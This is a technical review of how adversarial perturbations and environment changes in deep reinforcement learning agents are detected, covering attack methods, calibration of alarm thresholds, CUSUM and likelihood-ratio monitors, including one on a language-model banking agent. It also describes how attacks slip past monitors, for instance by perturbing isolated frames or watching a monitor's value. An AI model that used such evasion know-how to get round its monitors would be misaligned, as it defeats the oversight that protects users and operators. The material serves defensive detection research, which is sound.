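# Detecting Adversarial Perturbations and Environment Changes in Deep Reinforcement Learning from the Policy's Own Behaviour

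## Reinforcement learning agents, what can go wrong with their inputs, and what a detector can watch

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers usually freeze the network after training and deploy it, and it then maps every input to some action, whether or not the input makes sense. If a sensor breaks, an attacker tampers with the readings, or the environment begins to respond differently, the agent keeps acting, often badly, without raising an error. Researchers have therefore built detectors that run beside the agent and raise an alarm when its behaviour, or the relationship between its actions and their results, departs from normal.

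### The loop of observation and action

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a small simulated game in which a craft must land on a pad, is a simple example of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its tilt, its rate of turn, and two flags that record whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The game moves the craft according to its physics and returns a reward and the next observation. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100, and a crash subtracts 100. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it counts as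 a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions, written $\pi(a \mid o)$. Two more functions measure how good a situation is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows the policy after that:

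$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the Q-function and always takes the action with the highest value. Other training methods, such as A3C, TRPO and PPO, produce a network that outputs action probabilities directly.

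The state is the true condition of the environment, and the observation is what the policy receives. The two are nearly identical in an undisturbed lunar lander, but many faults are mismatches between them.

Deployed agents, such as a real lander, often have no reward signal, so a detector cannot rely on the obvious warning sign, a fall in reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward function is used only during training.

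### Where a fault can enter

Observations are the most studied entry point. A sensor can be noisy, drop out, or deliver its readings late, and an attacker can alter them on purpose. The true state stays the same in each case. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal description, in which an adversary $\nu$ replaces the state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$ from a limited set $B(s)$ of neighbours of $s$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. In the paper's example, a car hits a wall because it plans its route from a slightly inaccurate GPS position.

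Faults can also occur in the actuators, the parts that carry out actions. For example, the policy may command the main engine but something else fires. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark that tests detectors on a frozen DQN lander, simulates this with an engine that increasingly fails to respond to commands and instead repeats one held action.

The third place is the transition dynamics, the rules that determine how the environment responds to an action. The lunar lander's gravity setting is −10 by default and can range from 0 to −12, and the game can add wind and turbulence. Mittag and colleagues multiply the change in state at each step by a factor of up to 2.5. In one version the factor jumps at once, in another it rises over 200 steps, like gradual wear in a joint, and in a third it applies only when the agent fires the main engine. Attackers can also change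 the dynamics. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversaries that learn to apply forces or shift physical parameters while the agent runs.

A broken actuator and a change in physics are hard for an agent to tell apart, because in both cases the usual action no longer has the usual result. Schott and colleagues classify them together for that reason.

Someone who falsifies rewards during training can teach an agent bad habits. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares this to poisoning a classifier's training data. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the agent no longer learns from rewards, so false ones can't teach it new bad habits, but any earlier damage stays in the network.

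Other agents are the last entry point. An opponent in a shared game can act in ways that lead the victim into situations it handles badly. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, lists such opponents among the known methods of attack. The victim's observations are still accurate in this case, and only the opponent's behaviour has changed.

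These channels differ in how much of the episode a perturbation affects. Schott and colleagues note that a perturbed observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the action the policy takes at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics, even for one step, affects everything afterwards. An observation perturbation can therefore be harmless, and it can even help. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked several lander agents and found that a poorly trained PPO agent scored higher under attack than without it, at least when the perturbations were small. A detector that flags those steps correctly identifies a perturbation, even though the perturbation has not harmed the landing.

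Most of these faults can be either natural or malicious, and the two are hard to separate because the detector receives the altered value and not its cause. A position reading that is three metres off looks the same whether a building reflected the signal or somebody forged it. The same mathematical framework also covers both cases. Zhang and colleagues interpret their adversary as the worst case of ordinary measurement error, and *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) adopts the same framework with an "adversary" that is a fixed part of the environment. Any difference would come from how the error is selected. An attacker picks an error from $B(s)$ that hurts this particular policy, while a failing sensor's errors are not targeted at the policy. That difference may show in the policy's response even when it cannot be seen in the reading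 itself.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

The basic recipe comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$o' = o + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(\theta,o,y)\big).$$

The loss $J$ measures how far the output of a network with weights $\theta$ is from the answer $y$. The gradient shows which direction of change in each input number raises the loss, and the attacker moves every input number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Small changes are enough because their effects add up. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same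 size mostly cancels out, since its expected effect on such a unit is zero.

The other common attacks vary this idea:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, repeats small FGSM steps and pulls the result back into the allowed range after each.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises the squared distance to the original input plus a penalty that falls to zero once the wrong answer wins.
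- DeepFool treats the boundary between two answers as flat, steps to the nearest such boundary, and repeats until the answer flips.
- The elastic-net attack adds the sum of absolute changes to the Carlini-Wagner distance, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer inputs.

FGSM and PGD use a fixed perturbation budget, while the other three attacks are designed to keep the perturbation as small as possible. Those three therefore tend to stop just past the point where the decision changes, unless the attacker sets a wider margin.

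A policy has no correct label to attack, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the agent's preferred action as correct and perturbed the input to push the agent away from it. A DQN's hard choice of the top action gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they converted its Q-values into smooth probabilities for the attack. They tested agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In many cases an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more, even though a perturbation that small disappears when the frame is stored as an 8-bit image. When they instead let the attack make large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one agent also worked on others trained for the same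 game, though less well, so an attacker did not need the victim's weights.

In the same year, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, asked how often an attacker has to act. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, had little effect, but the attack was very effective when it perturbed about 120 frames chosen because the agent's value estimate was high and it was close to scoring. Such an attack is harder to detect with a score averaged over a long stretch of play, because the many unperturbed frames dilute the signal.

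Later attackers need even less. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares using only recordings of the task being done safely, which need not come from the victim. During the attack, the attacker reads and alters the current observation.

The lander is also vulnerable, though less dramatically than the Atari agents. Mohan and colleagues averaged each agent's return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divided by its clean return, so 1.0 means no damage. Their DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. An agent trained with SAC, a method for continuous engine control, scored 0.967 under FGSM and only 0.590 under PGD. PGD is the stronger optimiser, but it can do less harm than FGSM, as it did to the DQN, because both attacks maximise a loss at the current step and neither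 targets the return over the whole episode.

### What a detector can read

Detectors differ in how much of the agent they need to open up. From most access to least, the available signals are:

1. Input gradients: how strongly the network's output would change if each number in the observation moved a little. The detector needs the weights and must differentiate through them.
2. Hidden activations, the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an observation.
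3. Action probabilities or Q-values, the network's final outputs before it settles on an action.
4. The sequence of actions actually chosen.
5. The external stream of observations and actions, with no view of the network at all. The eight detectors of Mittag and colleagues work from this kind of record, which in their benchmark also includes the rewards.

More access to the network does not always make a better detector. Looking inside can help because a perturbation too small to notice in the image can still change the network's output a lot. But in a policy without memory, every internal quantity depends only on the current observation. If a fault delivers the lander's readings ten steps late, each reading is still an ordinary observation that produces ordinary gradients, activations and probabilities. Only a comparison with the preceding readings and actions can expose the delay. Similarly,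 when an engine is stuck, the command looks sensible and the trouble appears in what happens next. This limit is slightly weaker for the Atari policies of Huang and colleagues, because their input is a stack of the last four frames.

### Measuring a detector on a running agent

A detector computes a score at each step or over a window of steps, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set from clean runs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of perturbed units (steps, windows or whole episodes) that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean units that it flags. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the unit, because a detector that rarely flags a clean step may still flag most clean episodes.

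The AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random perturbed sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Many benchmarks also report the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of perturbed samples, where a detector no better than chance has an FPR of about 0.95. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the next alarm. Mittag and colleagues start each fault at step 166 of 500 and record a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps, the rest of the episode, so a long average delay in their results can mean slow alarms or missed faults.

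These measures come from fields such as image classification and suit a running agent less well. Misreading one test image does not change the next one a classifier receives, but an agent's actions affect its later observations. If a false reading makes the lander fire its left engine, the craft tilts, and the next observation is accurate but would not have occurred in the undisturbed run. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the harm may take several steps to appear. It is therefore debatable how to label steps where the sensor is working properly again but the agent is still dealing with the consequences.

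It also becomes hard to choose what to compare a perturbed step with, because the early and late parts of a clean landing differ anyway. When Mittag and colleagues labelled everything after step 166 of entirely clean runs as faulty, one of their detectors reached an AUROC of 0.812. They therefore compare each faulty step with the same time step of a clean run from the same random seed, which lowered that detector's average AUROC over real faults from 0.901 to 0.539. This only partly solves the problem, because the two runs drift apart once a fault changes the agent's path. Their results for sensor noise, dropout and delay are also weak evidence about an agent that acts on bad readings, because they ran the agent cleanly and altered the stored record afterwards.

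The same feedback makes false alarms more harmful. One defence tested by Mohan and colleagues flagged suspicious observations from recent statistics and replaced them with the last observation it had accepted. With this defence, the DQN lander's relative score under FGSM fell from 0.793 to −2.018. The scores under the other two attacks were almost the same, at −2.019 and −2.027, which suggests that the attacks hardly mattered and that the defence did the damage by feeding the agent stale readings, which are themselves an observation fault.

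## How a score becomes an alarm, and how false alarms accumulate

A false alarm can do more damage than an attack, as happened when the lander's defence replaced good readings with stale ones. Choosing the threshold is therefore as important as choosing the score.

### Setting a threshold from clean runs

To calibrate a detector, an engineer runs the frozen agent in its normal environment, records the score at every step, and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of $\mu+2.33\sigma$ flags 1% of clean steps and a threshold of $\mu+3.09\sigma$ flags 0.1%. Many scores have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so these thresholds raise more false alarms than intended. Using a percentile of the recorded scores avoids this problem, because 1% of them lie above the 99th percentile whatever their distribution.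 Mittag and colleagues use a high percentile for most of their detectors, and for one of them the highest score on held-out clean data. A threshold this high can make a detector raise the alarm late even if it ranks faulty steps well above clean ones, so a good AUROC does not guarantee a short delay.

The amount of clean data limits how low the FPR can go. If an engineer has recorded $n$ clean scores and the next clean score comes from the same source, it has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of being the highest so far. Even a threshold at the recorded maximum therefore has an expected FPR of $1/(n+1)$. When false alarms are counted per episode, $n$ is the number of clean episodes, so a 10% false-alarm rate needs at least 9 and a 1% rate needs at least 99. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot policies, used only five calibration runs outside simulation. That is too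 few for a 10% threshold, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for those runs.

A threshold also goes out of date when normal behaviour changes. In simulation, the same work compared a fixed threshold with one that kept updating after deployment. The fixed threshold raised false alarms on 8.2% to 23.2% of successful episodes, depending on the test suite, and the updating one on 8.2% to 8.9%. When several changes happened together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37% even with updating. A threshold that adjusts to recent scores also risks adjusting to a slowly developing fault, and so missing it.

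### From steps to episodes

At a per-step FPR of 1%, a 1,000-step episode contains 10 false alarms on average. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the per-step FPR. With $p=0.01$ and $n=1{,}000$, only about one clean episode in 23,000 passes without an alarm. Bringing the rate down to 1% of episodes requires a per-step FPR of about 0.001%, a thousand times lower. An engineer would need about 100,000 clean steps to see even one score that high.

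This is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is under attack, and the detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, both per step. Over 1,000 steps it raises an average of 0.99 true alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. A perfect TPR would hardly change that share, but an FPR of 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, and an FPR of 0.001% would raise it to 99%. The rate of attack matters just as much. Kos and Song's timed attack on Pong perturbed roughly a tenth of the frames, and during such an episode about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Most false alarms come from the long periods of ordinary operation between attacks.

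### What correlated scores change

Neighbouring steps of an episode are rarely independent. A lander that tilts unusually far at one step is still tilted at the next, so a score that depends on tilt stays high for a while. This correlation over time, or autocorrelation, doesn't change the average of 10 false alarms per 1,000 steps, but it groups them into bursts. If each burst lasts 20 steps, one occurs every two episodes on average, and if bursts occur independently, about 39% of clean episodes contain at least one. A 1% episode rate then requires a per-step FPR of about 0.02%, twenty times the rate allowed under independence.

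The share of alarmed steps that are real stays at 9%, but the share of real alarms changes if an operator counts each burst as one alarm. If the attacks hit isolated steps, there are about two true alarms for every false burst, so two thirds of the alarms are real. If the same number of attacked steps is grouped into one 100-step attack every 100,000 steps, there is one true burst for every 50 false ones, and only about 2% of the alarms are real.

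Autocorrelation does more harm to scores averaged over a window. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$, so a threshold $0.233\sigma$ above the mean should flag 1% of clean windows. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with lag, the standard deviation of the average is about $0.41\sigma$, and the same threshold flags about 29% of clean windows. Calibrating on the window averages corrects the threshold, although overlapping windows give less information than the same number of independent windows.

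A simpler safeguard is to calibrate on whole episodes. The engineer records the highest score in each clean episode and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. This makes no assumption about how steps within an episode depend on each other, but it requires at least 99 clean episodes that resemble future ones in length and conditions.

### Adding up small deviations

A small fault may never push a single score past a strict threshold, yet it can keep the score slightly high for hundreds of steps. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such deviations:

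$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-v-k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the score at step $t$, $v$ is its clean mean, and $k$ is a slack term that makes the sum $g_t$ tend to fall during clean operation. The sum never drops below zero, so a long clean period cannot push it low enough to hide a later fault. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold $h$.

In the run below, $v=1.0$, $k=0.5$ and $h=3$, and a fault begins at step 5.

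| Step | Score $e_t$ | $e_t-v-k$ | $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 (fault begins) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth faulty step, although no single score exceeds 2.4. With $h=1.5$ it would have come on the third, but one stray clean score of 3.1 would also have set it off.

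Raising the threshold $h$ reduces false alarms much more than it delays detection. For independent, normally distributed scores and a slack of $0.5\sigma$, standard approximations give an average of about 340 clean steps before a false alarm when $h=4\sigma$, and about 930 when $h=5\sigma$. The average delay in detecting a rise of one $\sigma$ grows only from about 8 steps to about 10. A false-alarm rate of 1% per 1,000-step episode requires $h\approx 9.7\sigma$, which increases the delay to about 20 steps. A single-step threshold with the same false-alarm rate is $4.26\sigma$ above the mean and would take about 1,800 steps on average to detect the same rise.

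CUSUM is worse than a single-step threshold at catching brief disturbances. A jump of $5\sigma$ on one step crosses the single-step threshold, but it adds only $4.5\sigma$ to the CUSUM sum, less than half the alarm threshold, and the sum then falls back toward zero. An attacker can exploit this by perturbing a few isolated frames, so a detector may need both rules, with the permitted false alarms divided between them.

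The slack has a natural value if the engineer knows what size of change to look for. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a score is under the changed distribution and under the clean one. For normal scores whose mean rises by $\delta$, its logarithm is

$$\ell_t=\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\Big(e_t-v-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big),$$

which is the CUSUM increment with $k=\delta/2$, apart from a constant factor. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) accumulates log-likelihood ratios directly. They fall on average before a change and rise after it, so no separate slack is necessary. It also uses a different threshold for each driving mode, and this gave shorter delays than a single global CUSUM at the same or lower false-alarm rates.

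CUSUM still needs calibration, and correlated scores make it easy to miscalibrate because a run of high clean scores accumulates just as high scores after a fault do. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied CUSUM to the errors of models that predict an agent's next observation, with a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018. With their main model, alarms on the lunar lander came on average 5.1 steps after a sensor fault and 6.7 steps after a change in dynamics. But the detector also flagged 7% to 8% of clean time points. If those flags fell at random, one would occur about every 13 steps, so the short delays may be partly due to chance. The false-alarm rate across their seven simulated tasks was around 10%, which they consider orders of magnitude too high for practical use.

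Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, calibrate CUSUM by episode instead. They run the sum over each held-out clean episode, record its maximum, and set the threshold so that 1% of those episodes exceed it. In their published pseudocode, however, the sum resets at zero during deployment but not during calibration. A sum that resets can never be lower than one that does not, so a detector built exactly as written would raise false alarms in more than 1% of clean episodes. The pseudocode also includes no slack, so the clean sum wanders further from zero the longer an episode lasts, and a threshold set on short episodes would be too low for long ones.

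### A test for falling rewards

When an operator can still observe rewards, a fall in them is the most direct evidence that the agent is doing worse. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test for this case that uses the correlation between rewards at different steps. In their HalfCheetah task, where a simulated two-dimensional robot must run as fast as possible, rewards were correlated across hundreds of steps, and their mean and variance changed during the episode.

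They treat a whole episode of $T$ rewards as a single vector. From recorded clean episodes they estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, which holds the variance of every step and the covariance of every pair of steps. The test computes a weighted sum of the observed rewards $X$,

$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

and reports a deterioration if $s$ falls below a threshold. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ contains only ones, and $\Sigma$ repeats $\Sigma_0$ for each episode in the data, cutting it short if the last episode is incomplete. The test can therefore raise an alarm in the middle of an episode.

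The inverse matrix gives less weight to noisy steps and to steps with overlapping information. If two steps are independent and one has four times the variance of the other, the noisier step gets a quarter of the other's weight. If three steps have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the weights are about 0.53, 0.53 and 1, so the correlated pair together gets only slightly more weight than the third step.

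Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more deteriorations if the rewards are jointly normal and the fall is equal at every step. Without normality, their test is still at least as powerful as the plain average when there are many episodes. Its advantage for a given fall in reward is

$$G=\frac{\sqrt{AB}}{T},$$

where $A$ is the sum of all the entries of $\Sigma_0$ and $B$ is the sum of all the entries of its inverse. $G$ is the factor by which the weighting increases the size of the fall relative to the noise. For two independent steps with variances of 1 and 4 it is 1.25. It can be far larger in practice, because in their Pendulum task the variances of different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude.

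Real deteriorations often affect only part of an episode, so a second version, the partial test, subtracts the clean means, multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and sums only the lowest values (the lowest 90% in the experiments). A mixed test runs the partial test alongside the plain average and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in the means of several variables at once.

Running any of these tests repeatedly brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms. The HalfCheetah monitor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, or 2,000 times. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, that would mean 100 false alarms on average. Greenberg and Mannor control the rate for the whole run with a simulation, which they call BFAR:

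1. Draw whole clean episodes at random from the record and join them into a long artificial run. This keeps the correlations within each episode.
2. Apply every test at every point where the real monitor would apply it, and keep the smallest p-value, the result that looks most like a deterioration.
3. Repeat many times, and set the threshold so that 5% of the artificial runs would raise an alarm.

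Each monitor also used two lookback periods at once, the last 5 and the last 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and the last 3 and the last 30 in the other tasks. The simulation includes both periods, so the 5% covers them together. The simulation assumes that episodes are independent, which would not hold under slow wear or changing weather.

The experiments used agents with frozen policies in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking task. Each scenario had 100 test runs, and calibration used 3,000 to 10,000 clean episodes. False-alarm rates in unchanged environments were close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty for using the motors, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test detected it poorly. The plain average missed the change in Pendulum even when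 the penalty rose to 300% of its original value. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, these standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten whole episodes, because they gave the noisy later steps too much weight.

The weighting can also go wrong. In Pendulum with a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and neither the uniform nor the partial test handled this well. The mixed test was never far behind the best of its three parts. With a shorter pole, the weighted tests correctly detected a change, but they raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up.

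A detection delay of a few episodes is more acceptable for wear and slow drift than for an attack that can crash a lander within one episode. The need for clean data is less of an obstacle, since 300 episodes gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. The method also doesn't require the signal to be a reward, so an agent without access to rewards could apply the same weights and simulation to any score it can record over repeated episodes.

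### Why reward is a noisy signal

An episode's total reward varies even when nothing is wrong, because starting positions and random events differ. If the agent is still learning, its exploration and changing policy add more variation. A change that has little immediate effect on performance may also not show up in the reward, which usually falls only after the harm has begun.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) shows how difficult this makes detection. In its task, one agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to another, which must move to that goal. Both agents keep learning throughout, unlike the frozen agents in most of this field. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, either the landmark colours or the reward function changes.

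Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averages the total reward over the last eight episodes and measures how much that average has been fluctuating. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the ten most recent fluctuation values with earlier ones. The researchers also tried the test directly on the averaged rewards and on the raw rewards. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the delay in episodes.

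| Change | Input to the test | Delay | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | PPR | 250.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward function | Smoothed reward | 103.7 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Reward function | Raw reward | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 | 0 |
| Landmark colours | PPR | 261.7 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Landmark colours | Smoothed reward | 52.0 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
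| Landmark colours | Raw reward | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 | 0 |

The smoothed reward raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. Alarms at that rate would produce delays of roughly 50 to 100 episodes by chance, so its seemingly fastest detection is weak evidence that it responded to the change. PPR raised a false alarm only about every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of around 250 episodes is better evidence. However, PPR raised about as many alarms after the change as before, and an operator would have had no obvious way to tell which alarm was real.

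The test's nominal false-alarm rate was 0.02% per episode, or about 4 false alarms in 20,000 episodes. Autocorrelation probably explains most of the excess over that rate. Each eight-episode average shares seven episodes with the one before it, so ten consecutive averages tend to lie close together and differ from earlier ones even when nothing has changed.

PPR was also sensitive to its settings. Giving recent fluctuations less weight cut the delay in detecting the colour change to 141.7 episodes but raised the number of earlier false alarms from 8.3 to 44.3. Giving them full weight removed every alarm, including the correct ones. An engineer would have to choose these settings before knowing what kind of change to expect.

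### When there are too few observations

A monitor can also fail because a run ends before enough evidence accumulates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies a likelihood-ratio monitor to recorded runs of a language-model agent doing simulated banking tasks. The score for each task is whether the agent violated a security rule. The monitor compares a clean violation rate of 0.05 with an alternative of 0.50. A violation adds $\ln(0.50/0.05)=2.30$ to the evidence, and a task without one changes it by $\ln(0.50/0.95)=-0.64$. The alarm level is $\ln 20=3.00$, so no alarm can come before the second violation, however severe the first one was.

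This alarm level limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. At the clean rate, each task multiplies the likelihood ratio by an average of $0.05\times10+0.95\times0.526=1$. The ratio starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the tasks are not independent, as long as the probability of a violation, given what came before, never exceeds 0.05. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses the same standard, a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM cannot meet this standard over an unlimited run, because its sum keeps restarting from zero and ordinary noise eventually carries it over any fixed threshold.

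Singh's shortest runs had four tasks, and any two violations were enough to trigger an alarm. With a violation rate of 0.50, 69% of such runs would contain at least two. The monitor raised an alarm and stopped 31 of 48 attacked runs (65%). Violations per run fell only from 2.00 to 1.56. There were no false alarms in 48 clean runs, but this is weak evidence because the agent committed no violations in them.

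Longer runs did not help when violations were less frequent. In one set of 50 attacked runs with eight tasks each, there were 1.72 violations per run on average, or 0.215 per task. At a rate of 0.218, the monitor's evidence neither rises nor falls on average, so in these runs it had almost no tendency to rise. The monitor stopped 17 runs, after an average of six tasks, and prevented 0.18 violations per run.

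A monitor that averages the likelihood ratio over many alternative rates covers these weaker attacks, but it also needs time. It stopped 25 of the four-task runs and 14 of the eight-task runs, fewer than the original monitor each time. In live runs of 24 tasks against an attacker who could see the monitor's current value, the averaging monitor did better, stopping 45 of 48 runs while the original stopped 38. Neither raised a false alarm in 48 clean runs. Violations fell from 12.00 per run to 3.81 with the averaging monitor and 4.71 with the original, partly because a stopped run carries out fewer tasks.

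The guarantee against false alarms delays detection if an attack starts late. After 20 clean tasks, the original monitor's evidence is about −12.8, so it would take seven violations in a row to raise an alarm. With the same increments and alarm level, CUSUM would need only two, because its sum would still be zero.

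## Gradients and curvature of the policy around an observation

An attacker perturbs an observation by searching nearby inputs for one where the policy selects a worse action. The policy's output may change differently around that input than around observations from ordinary play. A detector with access to the network's weights can check for this by shifting the observation slightly and measuring how the output changes. The detectors that do this for reinforcement learning agents need clean runs to set a threshold, but no examples of attacks.

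### Earlier tests for image classifiers

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tested images by adding random noise to them. Their score uses the classifier's logits, the raw outputs $f_y(x)$ that a softmax turns into class probabilities. If the classifier's answer is $y$ and $z$ is some other class, then

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

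is the amount by which the noise $\eta$ shifts the balance towards $z$. The odds-ratio test averages this shift over many draws of noise and standardises it with the mean and standard deviation for that pair of classes on clean images. It flags the image if the shift towards any class exceeds that pair's threshold.

The test works because an adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so noise partly undoes it. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of an attacked image's true class faster than that of any other class, though never enough to make it the most probable class. They also found that attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, which rules out closeness to a boundary as the explanation.

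On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of PGD images and flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of clean ones. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it detected at least 99.6%, with an FPR of at most 1.9%. Its results were slightly worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 91.6% and an FPR of 4.8%.

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used gradients with respect to the network's weights rather than its input. They gave each image a label that marks every class as correct and measured how much the weights in each layer would have to change to fit it. They then trained a small second network to distinguish clean from attacked images using these measurements. Across six attacks and two architectures on CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.985. However, they trained and tested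 it on the same kinds of attack, so these results are little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

### The cost of an observation and the first-order score

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, developed two scores for reinforcement learning agents. Both start from a cost, the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution over actions $\tau$:

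$$J(o,\tau)=-\sum_a \tau(a)\log\pi(a\mid o).$$

An agent's observations aren't labelled with correct actions, so the detector puts all the weight of $\tau$ on $a^*$, the policy's most probable action at the observation it received. Huang and colleagues made the same choice to attack policies, and *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, describes it as assuming that the policy is optimal. With this $\tau$, $J$ simplifies to $J(o,a^*)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid o)$, which is zero if $a^*$ has probability 1 and 0.69 if it has probability 0.5. The detector keeps $a^*$ fixed while it moves the observation, even if another action becomes more probable.

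The first-order score is the change in cost under one draw of small random noise:

$$K(o,\eta)=J(o+\eta,a^*)-J(o,a^*).$$

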